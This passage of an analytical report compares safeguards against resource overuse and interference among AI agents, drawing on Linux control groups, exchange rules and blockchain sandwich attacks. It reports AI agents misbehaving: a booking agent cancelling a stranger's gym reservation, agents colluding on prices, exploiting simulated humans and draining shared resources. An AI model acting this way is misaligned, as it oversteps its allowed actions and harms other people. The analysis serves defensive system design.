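|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the resource | AI and cloud companies | The site's operator | The government |
| Can it identify users? | Usually, through paid accounts | Often not | Yes, if the service checks identity |
| Can it expand supply? | Yes, at great expense | Yes, but crawlers may pay nothing towards it | Yes, but often slowly |
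| Who bears much of the cost of rationing | Subscribers on cheap plans and small companies | Readers and the site's staff | People with little money or poor digital skills |

The biggest practical difference is whether a provider can identify its users. AI companies can combine quotas with prices because nearly every heavy user has an account and a means of payment. A website that anyone may read has neither for its readers, and CAPTCHA puzzles no longer reliably distinguish people from programs. Requiring every reader to log in would solve that problem but make the site much less open.

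Whether more supply is a good solution depends on who benefits. When Anthropic rents more chips, its customers pay for them and get more use out of Claude. When a public office hires more staff, people entitled to help may get it sooner. But if Wikimedia buys more servers to handle crawler traffic, it is subsidising much richer companies, which have no reason to stop at the new limit.

Some requests to public offices also do harm that neither extra capacity nor rationing can prevent. A few of the 84 cases involved organised campaigns, including mass challenges to voter registrations. Each challenge takes up officials' time, but a successful one also removes a voter from the roll. A limit of ten challenges per person would protect officials from overload, but each person could still get ten voters wrongly removed.

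## Safeguards in operating systems, exchanges and blockchains

Automated programs competed for shared machines, and damaged each other, long before any of them used a language model. Operating systems, stock exchanges and blockchains have all had to deal with both problems. Each has some measures that ration the shared resource and others that protect particular users, and each offers some evidence on whether one kind of measure could have made the other unnecessary.

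### Operating systems

An operating system shares one machine among many programs. Its scheduler decides which program runs next, switching between them many times a second. On Linux, which runs most servers, an administrator can put a program and everything it starts into a control group and decide how much of the machine that group gets. The Linux kernel documentation lists four ways to do this: weights, limits, protections and allocations. Weights set relative shares. If three groups with equal weights are all busy, each gets a third of the processor, and if one goes idle, the other two get half each. A limit caps what a group can use, even when the rest of the machine is idle. A protection keeps some of a resource, such as memory, for a group when others run short, and an allocation gives a group a fixed amount for its exclusive use.

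Control groups can also stop a program from getting a larger share of the processor by starting more processes. If a scheduler gives every process an equal turn, a program that starts nine processes gets 90% of the processor and another program with one process gets 10%. If each program has its own group and the groups have equal weights, each program gets half.

Other mechanisms stop programs from interfering with each other. Permissions determine which user accounts can read or change a file, and a program can normally shut down another only if both run under the same account. Namespaces go further by giving a program its own list of processes, files and network connections, so it can't shut down a process that isn't on its list.

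Suppose agents A and B share a server with 8 gigabytes of memory. The administrator uses control groups to limit each agent to half the processor and 4 gigabytes, but both run under the same account with no namespaces. A can therefore shut B down with one command. The command takes a tiny fraction of a second, so A stays far below its limits, and halving them would not prevent the shutdown.

Suppose the administrator does the reverse and sets up separate accounts and namespaces but no limits. A can't access B or its files. B is using 5 gigabytes in a single process, and A starts forty processes that use 0.1 gigabytes each, so together they need 9 gigabytes. When memory runs out, Linux usually kills the process using the most, which is B. A has caused its rival to be killed without acting on it, and any other program that used as much memory would have had the same effect. A limit of 2 gigabytes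 on A would have prevented this.

Control groups depend on file permissions. Administrators set the limits by writing numbers into files, so a program with permission to change those files could raise its own limit or escape it by moving to another group. The kernel documentation describes "delegation containment", which stops someone who manages one part of the group hierarchy from moving processes into or out of that part.

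Dividing a resource can stop one program from spying on another. Two programs on the same processor often share its cache, a small store of recently used data. One program can time its own memory requests to work out what the other has been doing, even without permission to read the other's data. Giving each program a separate part of the cache prevents this, but it would not stop one program from shutting the other down.

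### Stock exchanges

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, *Article 48 Systems resilience, circuit breakers and electronic trading* requires exchanges to have enough capacity for peak volumes of orders and messages. A technical standard sets the minimum at twice the highest number of messages per second in the previous five years, counting changes and cancellations as well as orders, as Better Regulation's *Article 11 Trading venues' capacity* shows.

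Exchanges must also monitor the ratio of unexecuted orders to completed trades, limit it where appropriate, and be able to slow the flow of orders when capacity is at risk. The version of the standard in the British financial regulator's handbook, FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, includes a "kill functionality" that cancels a member's unexecuted orders in certain cases, such as when the order book contains duplicates sent in error. In 2025 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, proposed recasting the standard to include new rules on circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price moves, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025).

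A separate law, the Market Abuse Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014*, 2014), bans manipulation. It covers harm that counting messages would not reveal. In spoofing, for example, a trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares at a good price first places an order to buy 50,000. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The trader sells to them and cancels the large order, having sent only three messages. Firms can also overload an exchange without any manipulation, for example if a surprise interest-rate decision leads a thousand of them to send a hundred orders each in the same second.

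Quote stuffing (flooding an exchange with short-lived orders) falls under both sets of rules. Suppose an exchange can process 100,000 messages a second, which exactly meets the standard because its five-year peak is 50,000. It is receiving 40,000 a second when a firm sends 45,000 orders and cancels them all within one second, adding 90,000 messages. By the end of that second, 30,000 messages are waiting, and a new one takes 0.3 seconds to get through. Rival traders now see out-of-date prices. The firm knows why, can ignore its own messages, and has time to trade on another exchange where prices are current.

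The capacity rule makes this attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. It can also let the attacker raise the exchange's costs for the next five years. If the exchange's records include the flood, the highest recorded rate becomes 130,000 messages a second, so the exchange must build capacity for 260,000.

A daily limit on unexecuted orders may not help much, because an exchange member can still send far too many messages at once. A weekly quota on AI use can have the same problem. A cap on each member's messages per second would work better.

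The Market Abuse Regulation treats orders and cancellations that disrupt or delay an exchange's systems, or make genuine orders harder to identify, as possible manipulation. To count as manipulation, they must also have, or in some cases be likely to have, a further effect, such as giving misleading signals about supply and demand or holding a price at an artificial level. A faulty program that floods an exchange with orders might therefore breach the exchange's limits without counting as manipulation. The FCA handbook similarly lists prolonged interference with how the market arrives at prices and a system reaching its capacity as separate signs of disorderly trading.

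The law therefore treats quote stuffing as both a capacity problem and a form of manipulation. The capacity rules can stop a flood of orders before anyone has worked out its purpose, and the manipulation ban lets a regulator punish the firm afterwards. These texts establish what the law requires, but not how well the rules or the ban work.

### Bidding wars and sandwich trades

The best measurements come from blockchains, which are public records of transactions kept by many computers. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs, including exchanges where people trade digital tokens. It processes transactions in batches called blocks, which have limited room. Ethereum measures each transaction's computing work in units of "gas". Each sender offers a price per unit, which gives whoever assembles the block a reason to put the highest bidders first.

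*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) records how trading bots competed for those first positions. In November 2018, somebody offered to buy a token at ten times the market price, probably by mistake. The first bot to trade could buy the tokens for less elsewhere on the exchange and sell them to the buyer, for a gain of about $267. Because pending transactions were public, two competing bots could each see the other's bid and raise their own, and they sent 85 bids in total within 14 seconds. Daian and colleagues call this a priority gas auction.

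The winner paid only about $5 in fees. The loser's transaction went into the same block but failed, and the loser still paid about $1.50. Both bots kept raising their bids for several seconds after sending the ones that ended up in the block, presumably because the result hadn't reached them yet. This was resource competition, because the bots wanted the same position in the block and neither changed the other's transaction. It wasted dozens of extra messages, and the failed transaction took up room that someone else could have used.

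Bots can also use their position to exploit a particular trader. On many of these exchanges, people trade with a program that holds a pool of two currencies and sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds 100 coins and 10,000 tokens, the product is 1,000,000. Ignoring fees, a trader who pays in 10 coins gets 10,000 − 1,000,000/110, or about 909 tokens.

In a sandwich trade, a bot sees a trader's order before it goes through and buys first. For example, a trader offers 10 coins, which would buy 909 tokens from a pool. The bot spends 10 coins first and gets 909 tokens. This raises the price, so the trader's 10 coins buy only 758 tokens, 17% fewer. The bot then sells its tokens back to the pool for 11.8 coins, making a profit of 1.8 coins. Traders can set the smallest amount they will accept, but the bot can use that limit to work out how far it can push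 the price.

Real losses are often smaller. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a trade in which the victim received 5.8% fewer tokens and the bot made about $130. The bidding allocates block space, and with respect to that resource a sandwich is interference, because two unrelated transactions of the same size on either side of the victim's would have cost the victim nothing.

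### What separate auctions changed

Most of Ethereum's bidding has since moved off the public network. Bots now send sealed bids to specialised companies that assemble blocks, and can bid to have a bundle of transactions included in a fixed order. Rivals no longer have to outbid each other in public dozens of times. But bundles are also well suited to sandwich trades, because a bot can place its two transactions immediately before and after the victim's.

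Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, counted 1.79 million sandwich attacks on publicly visible Ethereum trades between July 2023 and June 2026. The bots made a profit before fees in 98.9% of them. In most attacks, no other transaction came between the bot's trades and the victim's. The auction had made the bidding more orderly but had not protected the traders the bots were bidding to exploit.

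Fiercer bidding among attackers doesn't protect the traders they target. Ethereum sometimes discards a block that arrives too late, which exposes any private trades in it. When those trades then also appeared on the public network, many bots competed to attack them. The bots paid 76% of their gross profit in fees, and the median attack earned one cent. When the trades didn't appear there, fewer bots noticed them, fees were only 11% of gross profit, and the median attack earned $37. Competition moved money from the attackers to whoever assembled the block, but the victims didn't get it back.

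The effect on waste is easiest to measure on Arbitrum, a faster network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Arbitrum used to process transactions strictly in order of arrival, so bots sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would get through first. In *First-Spammed, First-Served*, Gogol, Schneider and Tessone (2025) found that bots on fast networks often preferred sending duplicates to bidding higher, and that the problem grew after an upgrade in March 2024 made transactions cheaper.

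Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, explain why. Suppose N bots want an opportunity worth V, each copy costs C, and a bot's chance of winning is its share of all the copies. In equilibrium, the total number of copies is

K = ((N − 1)/N) × (V/C).

If five bots compete for a $10 opportunity and each copy of a transaction costs 10 cents, they send 80 copies in total and spend $8 to win $10. If a copy costs one cent, they send 800 and still spend $8. Cheaper transactions therefore produce more wasted copies without leaving the bots better off.

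In April 2025, Arbitrum began auctioning an express lane one minute at a time. Everyone except the winner waits an extra 200 milliseconds, so most bots have less reason to send copies of the same transaction. Capponi and Zhu compared the two months before the change with the two months after. Repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by 0.70 standard deviations relative to four other networks. Their analysis of Arbitrum alone implies a fall of 36% to 44%, depending on which other factors they controlled for. Revenue from failed transactions and the auction rose.

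The benefit looks smaller over a longer period. Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed the auction until April 2026. The failure rate for all Arbitrum transactions fell only from 13.83% to 12.61%, and 30.49% of express-lane transactions failed. They conclude that the auction moved spam into the express lane instead of eliminating it. That conclusion seems too strong, since the lane accounted for only about one in nine failures. But three companies won 99.74% of the auctions, and the price fell sharply once one of them began reselling access to the other two.

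These findings may be compatible, because Capponi and Zhu counted repeated copies, whereas Messias and Torres counted every failure, including ordinary users' mistakes. The auction probably reduced the waste it was meant to reduce, at least at first. Auctions may not be the only remedy. *To Wait or To Probe* (2026) reports that spam took up a smaller share of block space after fast networks changed their configurations.

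Heimbach and colleagues found no bots regularly sandwiching trades on Arbitrum, before or after the auction began. Pending transactions there go to a single operator, and other users can't see them. Arbitrum had a great deal of wasteful racing but apparently few or no sandwiches, while Ethereum had an orderly auction and thousands of sandwiches, so fixing racing had little to do with fixing sandwiching.

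### How attacks continued

On Ethereum, many traders protected themselves by sending their transactions privately. The public share of trades fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026, and the number of sandwich attacks on public trades dropped sharply. Some private trades were still attacked. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwiches of private trades in November and December 2024, which cost the victims $409,236. Heimbach and colleagues, using stricter criteria, counted 30,607 over three years and traced all seven bots responsible to a single operator.

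Private channels still seem much safer than public ones. Those 30,607 attacks are less than 2% of all Ethereum sandwich attacks in the study, although private trades made up a large and growing share of all trades. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the count leaves out bots that mainly attacked public trades and only sometimes attacked private ones.

Part of the remaining risk came from another kind of auction. Some private channels show details of a trade to approved bots, which bid for the right to trade immediately after it and share the proceeds with the trader. The channels reject bids to trade ahead of the trader, but a bot can still use what it has seen. Nearly two-thirds of the private victims appeared in the records of at least one such channel. Two channels each hid some details, but a bot could match the same trade across their feeds and learn more than either revealed.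 This doesn't prove that the attacker used the feeds, although Heimbach and colleagues consider it plausible.

Another blockchain, Tron, tries to prevent interference by processing transactions in order of arrival, so a bot can't simply pay to get ahead of a trade it has seen. Tron claims that this rule blocks about 98% of attempts to get ahead. Heimbach and colleagues nevertheless found 38,567 sandwiches, probably by bots that spotted a trade early and had a faster connection to whoever was assembling the block. They dispute Tron's claim because each bot made a profit in 74% to 96% of its attacks. But their method detects only attacks in which the bot got ahead of its victim, so it can't show how many attempts the rule stopped. The rule may well have reduced the number of attacks.

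The largest losses were on Solana, where bots carried out 28 million sandwiches and kept about $345 million after fees. Solana has no public list of pending transactions, but until March 2024 a widely used service let bots see some of them. After the service closed this feed, organisations that support the network withdrew their backing from block producers suspected of helping attackers. The share of sandwiches from producers with unusually many attacks in their blocks eventually fell from 50% to 2%. But attacks rose from an average of 9,000 a day in the first period to 46,000, then settled at about 20,000. Most of the bots' trades were now in different blocks from their victims' trades, and the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps.

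One such app, Axiom, had marked 98.5% of its victims' transactions with a flag meant to prevent this kind of attack. The flag works only for transactions in one type of bundle. Most of the attacks seem to have come by another route, so a rule about what bots may do to traders has to cover every route.

### How far the comparison goes

| | Operating systems | Stock exchanges | Blockchains |
|---|---|---|---|
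| Rationing | Control groups | Spare capacity and limits on orders | Fees and auctions |
| Protecting particular users | Permissions and namespaces | Ban on manipulation | Hiding pending trades |
| When the protection works | Before the harm | Mostly afterwards | Before the harm, unless information leaks |
| Who is accountable | A user account | A member firm | Often nobody identifiable |

In all three fields, rationing the resource did not stop at least some serious interference. The protective measures differ mainly because operators have different degrees of control. An operating system can refuse a forbidden action. An exchange can't tell a dishonest order from an honest one when it arrives, but it can find the firm responsible later. Even that becomes harder when a member lets many clients trade through its connection, and the technical standard on EUR-Lex warns that access for an indeterminate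 number of people can put capacity at risk. On a blockchain, anyone can create a new address, so there may be nobody to punish, and protection has to rely mostly on concealment.

Operating systems are probably the closest model for AI agents that share a company's server, because one administrator controls everything. Agents from different companies that meet on a public website are more like traders on a blockchain, unless the website makes them identify whom they work for.

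The comparison has limits because most of the programs in these fields follow rules that a person wrote. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* describes how early trading algorithms depended heavily on human expertise. When an exchange or blockchain closed one route, people usually had to find the next one and rewrite their bots. A language-model agent can look for another route while working on a task. The gym-booking agent in Melbourne did this when it found it could cancel a stranger's reservation. Defences that took months to fail against human programmers might therefore fail much sooner against agents.

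Permissions should hold up best, since they block an action regardless of why a program attempts it. But they work only if the administrator has set them correctly, and an agent that runs under its user's account can usually do everything the user can. Permissions also don't take account of what a message means, so the operating system will deliver lies between two agents that have permission to write to each other.

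## The argument for separate safeguards

Operating systems, stock exchanges and blockchains all have some rules that ration a resource and others that protect particular users. This suggests that AI agents need both, but it doesn't prove it, because operators may simply have dealt with each problem as it came up. The argument for separate safeguards has four premises:

1. Resource competition and interference have different causes.
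2. A safeguard against one leaves the other largely open.
3. An operator can build both safeguards without either undermining the other.
4. The added protection is worth the added cost.

If all four hold, an operator whose agents share a scarce resource should have one rule for dividing it and another for what agents may do to each other. The rules count as separate safeguards if removing either would allow one of the harms again. By this test, a gym has two safeguards even if its interface only lets agents state their users' wishes. Letting agents cancel other people's requests would allow interference again, and serving requests in order of arrival would bring back the race to be first.

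The premise that the two harms have different causes matters least, because a harm's cause doesn't settle which safeguard will work. Similarly, illnesses can share a treatment without sharing a cause, or need different treatments despite having the same cause. But if the two harms do have different causes, it is less surprising when one safeguard fails to stop both.

### Different causes

One could object that scarcity causes both harms. An agent that fails to get a place by asking has a reason to look for another way. The booking agent in Melbourne removed a stranger from the waiting list for a full class. Rehm's lawmaking agents almost stopped proposing exile once they had a treasury. On this view, polling and cancelling are early and late stages of the same process, and ending the shortage would end both.

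Scarcity often motivates both overuse and interference, but interference also requires an opportunity. The agents that drained a shared energy reserve were short of electricity but never attacked each other, because they could only draw power. Scarcity is also not always necessary. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, some models exploited simulated humans even when resources were abundant.

Scarcity can also affect the two temptations in opposite ways. Suppose that only the number of places changes in the earlier gym example.

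| Places for ten people | Gain from being the first to poll | Gain from cancelling one rival in a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 | $0.11 |
| 3 | $5 | $0.33 |
| 6 | $2 | $0.67 |
| 9 | −$1 | $1 |
| 10 | −$2 | Nothing |

As the gym adds places, polling becomes less attractive and eventually loses money. Cancelling becomes more attractive until there is a place for everyone, at which point it gains an agent nothing. This pattern depends on places being allocated by a draw. On a waiting list, removing somebody ahead always moves an agent up. But the pattern shows that the two harms needn't increase or decrease together, even when the same shortage motivates both.

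### What one safeguard leaves open

The best evidence for the second premise comes from experiments in which agents had no way to interfere with each other, which is the most any access control could achieve. Agents in the bar game and on the shared server still overloaded the system, and the energy agents still drained their reserve. Conversely, Ethereum's auctions made bidding more orderly but did not stop sandwich trades. The safeguards do overlap to a limited extent, because fixed quotas remove one reward for disabling a rival.

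A better objection is that some measures help against both harms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes identity and logging as "foundational" because other controls depend on them. A gym that can link each request to a member can limit each member to one entry in the draw and stop members from cancelling each other's requests.

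Without reliable identities, a quota for each agent can fail, and so can a reputation score based on how many agents vouched for a seller. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents, so either rule would mean little there.

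However, verifying identities does not set rules for what anyone may do. If the gym verified all ten members and changed nothing else, their agents would still poll and could still cancel each other's requests. Logs are also insufficient on their own, because even perfect logs cannot connect a harmful action to the responsible party unless something links the agent to that party (Srinivasan, 2026).

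Monitoring is a stronger deterrent when a penalty follows. Suppose the gym excludes offenders from the next class, so each loses a chance worth $6. An agent gains 67 cents by cancelling a rival's request, so an 11% chance of getting caught is about enough to deter it. It gains $2 by being the first to poll, so deterring that takes a one-in-three chance. The same penalty could therefore deter both, but the gym would first have to ban both. If it banned only polling, it would have no grounds to penalise a cancellation it had logged.

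Agents can get around both rules by delegating. An agent that has used up its quota can ask another agent to run its job, and an agent that isn't allowed to cancel a booking can ask one that is. Security engineers call the second case a "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues recommend giving a helper agent only the permissions its task needs and checking its authority again at every important step. A system that also tracked whom each request was ultimately for could close both loopholes, but it would still need a quota and a list of permitted actions to check the request against.

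Better-aligned agents might also avoid both harms without any rules. An agent that cared about other people would neither cancel a stranger's booking nor flood the gym with requests. This seems more promising for interference than for resource competition. Refusing to cancel a rival's request costs an agent's user 67 cents and protects the rival from that agent, whatever the others do. But if an agent refuses to poll while nine others are polling, it costs its user $4 and the other nine keep competing.

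A single selfish agent can also undo everyone else's restraint. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a study of language-model agents sharing a fishery, one greedy outsider emptied the stock within two or three rounds despite social pressure. Reid and colleagues similarly expect an organisation whose agents hold back to lose out quickly to others whose agents don't.

Ten considerate agents competing for six places would still need a way to decide which four go without. Training agents to be considerate is therefore a poor substitute for an allocation rule, though it could replace some access control. The training would also have to be very reliable. If 10,000 agents a day had a chance to cancel a stranger's booking and training stopped 99.9% of them, ten a day would still do it.

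### Conflicts between safeguards

The third premise is the weakest as stated, because an allocation rule can create something to attack or trade. Agents can steal or trade places in a queue, as in the GPU experiment, and an agent can gain from disabling a rival under either redistribution or market pricing.

An agent can also exploit emergency measures to harm a rival. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers, which slow or pause the system when total use gets too high. Suppose five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and the server pauses all of them for ten minutes if requests exceed 20. Four agents ask for 3 units each. The fifth has no deadline but has a rival that does, so it asks for 9 units to trigger the pause. The total is 21, so the server pauses all five agents and the rival misses its deadline. A cap of 4 units per agent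 would prevent this, because five agents could never request more than 20.

*Restitution Over Deterrence* found a remedy for overfishing that targets individual agents by letting a majority vote to immediately return an agent's catch to the shared stock. Groups with this power did 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four model families, with eight runs in the comparison. But three agents in a group of five could use the same vote to take a fair catch from the other two, so the system would also need a rule that allows the vote only when an agent has taken more than its share.

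Access control can also make a shared resource harder to manage, since blocking all messages between agents would stop them not only from lying about overfishing but also from objecting to it.

These conflicts come from particular designs, and an operator can often choose a different one. A gym can draw names at a fixed time instead of keeping a waiting list. A server can delay reallocating a disabled agent's units. So the third premise is false if it means that any allocation rule works with any access control. It is much more plausible that most systems have some allocation rule and access control that work together, but an operator would have to test the two together to find such a pair.

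### Costs and cheaper alternatives

An operator might avoid the cost of a second safeguard by adding supply. If the gym had ten places, nobody would need to poll or cancel. This is a good solution if the operator can afford to end the shortage completely, but a smaller increase may give agents more reason to cancel, as it does in the gym's draw. Extra supply also doesn't protect an agent from a rival that wants its customers.

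Ordinary rate limits are much easier to implement, and a limit of one request a minute would end most polling and stop one agent from flooding the server. Rate limits help against attacks that need thousands of requests, but an agent can cancel a rival's booking with one. In four minutes, it could cancel the bookings of four of its nine rivals, leaving six names for six places and making its own place certain.

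The value of preventing a cancellation is harder to estimate. A draw saves the ten users the $20 they would spend on polling, but a permission check doesn't increase their total payoff, because a cancellation only moves value from the victim to the others. A gym that cared only about total value would have no reason to pay for the check.

One reply is that the victim made a valid request and no other member had a right to remove it, regardless of who gained. Another is that cancelling can start a new race. If any agent can cancel any request, each agent has to keep checking that its own request is still there. If this costs each user $2, as polling did, the ten users again spend $20 in total and lose the benefit of the draw, so a permission check that prevents such cancellations would be worth as much as the draw.

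This kind of check is easy to add where the service has accounts. The gym already records who made each booking, so its software only has to compare that name with the one on the cancellation request. The check is much harder where agents from many organisations interact without a shared account system. Reid and colleagues report that technical standards for agent identities exist, but that no widely trusted body issues the identities.

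Human approval can require even more work. If ten agents each take 60 actions an hour and a person needs 15 seconds to review each action, reviewing one hour of activity takes two and a half hours. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests may start approving them by reflex. They suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. If only one action in fifty affects somebody else's property and the person reviews only those, reviewing an hour of activity takes three minutes. Separating actions that affect a particular person from ordinary use of the resource therefore saves effort as well as adding protection.

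The fourth premise is most convincing for services that already have accounts and let agents change things that other people depend on. It is weak where nothing is scarce or where an agent's tools can't affect anyone else. For this reason, Reid and colleagues don't prescribe a fixed set of controls, and they accept that an organisation may need fewer when the possible harm is minor.

### What researchers and officials recommend

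Most recent research argues for a different separation, between safeguards on individual agents and safeguards on the system they share. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues defend this view in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They call the codebases, databases and computing power that agents share "artificial commons". Agents that behave well individually can still overuse a commons, so they want researchers to evaluate the "model-in-institution", meaning a model together with the rules it works under.

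This is a good argument for system-level rules, but it doesn't show whether an operator needs both a quota and a permission check, since both are system-level rules. The paper's list of failures includes over-extraction and "punishment cascades" without distinguishing agents competing through a resource from agents acting on each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say they don't have all the answers yet, and propose experiments that would vary the type of resource, the mix of agents, how the system enforces its rules and how it repairs mistakes.

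They also argue that sanctions should be proportional, reversible and interpretable by the agents. The need for interpretability conflicts with Reid and colleagues' advice to keep circuit-breaker thresholds secret so that agents can't exploit them. An agent can't learn much from a penalty without information about what triggered it. An operator could publish each agent's own limit and keep only the system-wide threshold secret.

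Several other papers take a similar institutional approach:

- *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a framework that would extend alignment from single models to the roles, incentives and accountability around them.
- *Institutional AI* (2026), a second paper with the same main title, tests the framework on simulated firms that can collude by limiting how much they produce.
- Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue for mediators that change agents' incentives when self-interest would harm the group.
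- *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) offers seven design principles and calls for systematic comparisons of different arrangements, while accepting that individual agents must be aligned too.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) has much the same theme. The idea is popular, but the number of papers on it is not separate evidence that it works.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* makes the stronger claim that existing agent-level safeguards alone cannot prevent the risks it studies. One of its experiments supports this well. GPT-4o always asked for clarification when it handled ambiguous requests on its own. When the same model ran a chain of travel or trading agents, the chain did not ask in any trial of four scenarios. One chain picked a town called Springfield without checking which Springfield the user meant. A model's good behavior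 on its own may therefore not carry over to a group, although these agents weren't competing for anything.

The evidence on competition is weaker. The paper reports that agents may continue to exploit a system despite warnings to behave fairly or avoid collusion, but the conditions it lists for its pricing and GPU-queue experiments don't include such a warning. In the pricing experiment, agents given three different sets of instructions colluded in one, none and three of five runs, respectively. These are too few runs to tell how much the wording mattered. The shared-server experiment provides better evidence, because changing the agents' priorities reduced throttling but didn't end it.

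*Emergent Risks* recommends measures such as auditing and fairness rules that the environment enforces, but it does not divide them into those for resource competition and those for interference.

Official advice after the Melbourne incident mostly concerns interference. ASD tells users to restrict their agents and approve what they do, and advises online services to scan their software for weaknesses and authenticate their users. A scan might have found both of the gym's faults. Authentication would not have been enough, because it confirms who is making a request but not whether that person may cancel someone else's booking. ASD's notice doesn't cover how a service should divide places when many agents ask for them at once and none breaks a rule.

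In practice, Reid and colleagues come closest to recommending separate safeguards. For "shared resource management failure", they suggest usage limits, prices, quotas, rationing and circuit breakers. They address unauthorised actions separately, through narrower permissions and repeated checks. They also suggest writing usage limits into agents' permission settings. The same settings would then control what an agent may do and how much it may use, but both rules would still be needed.

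But the framework is organised mainly by who governs the agents: one organisation, several that share an agreement, or nobody. This can hide a harm that occurs at more than one of these levels. The framework's first example of resource failure is a single organisation whose agents use up a shared daily allowance of API credits, yet the example appears only in the chapter on several organisations. A company that read only the chapter on running its own agents would find caps meant to contain runaway agents, but no advice on sharing a scarce resource among agents that are working normally.

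### Which safeguards cover which harms

The clearest test of the second premise would compare four versions of the same system: one with neither safeguard, one with only a quota, one with only a permission check, and one with both. If the premise is right, the quota alone would reduce overuse but leave most attacks, and the permission check alone would reduce attacks but leave most overuse. *House Rules* presents a testbed that might suit this experiment. Its agents play poker, trade code and talk in public, and researchers can change how the system scores them, whether they can review trades and which identities they can see.

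The evidence so far comes from separate settings. In the table below, "shown" means an experiment, a simulation or field data support the entry in at least one setting. "Argued" means the entry rests on reasoning or expert recommendations, and "untested" means there is no good evidence either way. Capture by a few has its own column because either kind of harm can lead to it.

Quotas are listed as shown to prevent capture because taking turns stopped one stream from filling a simulated network link. Prices do not prevent capture, since three companies won almost all of Arbitrum's auctions. Permission checks include limits on what agents can see, and far fewer sandwich attacks hit Ethereum trades hidden from the public. Monitoring is not enough to prevent depletion, since many groups in GovSim emptied their lake even though the program reported every catch. The results for training come from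 changes to agents' instructions, so training itself might work better or worse.

Quotas and permission checks are the only pair of safeguards that, between them, have a demonstrated benefit in every column of the table. Nobody has shown that they keep those benefits when an operator combines them.

| Safeguard | Overload | Depletion | Capture by a few | Attack on a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota or fair share | Helps: shown | Helps: shown | Helps: shown | Removes one motive: argued |
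| Price or auction | Helps: shown | Helps: argued | Does not prevent it: shown | Does not prevent it: shown |
| Random access | Helps when places are scarce: shown | Untested | Helps if each user has one entry: argued | Does not prevent it: argued |
| Permission check | Does not prevent it: shown | Does not prevent it: shown | Blocks some methods: argued | Helps: shown |
| Reliable identity | Supports quotas: argued | Supports quotas: argued | Stops one user posing as many: argued | Supports permission checks and penalties: argued |
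| Monitoring | Helps if it triggers a limit: argued | Not enough alone: shown | Helps if penalties follow: argued | Helps if penalties follow: argued |
| Training or instructions | Helps somewhat: shown | Helps somewhat: shown | Untested | Untested |
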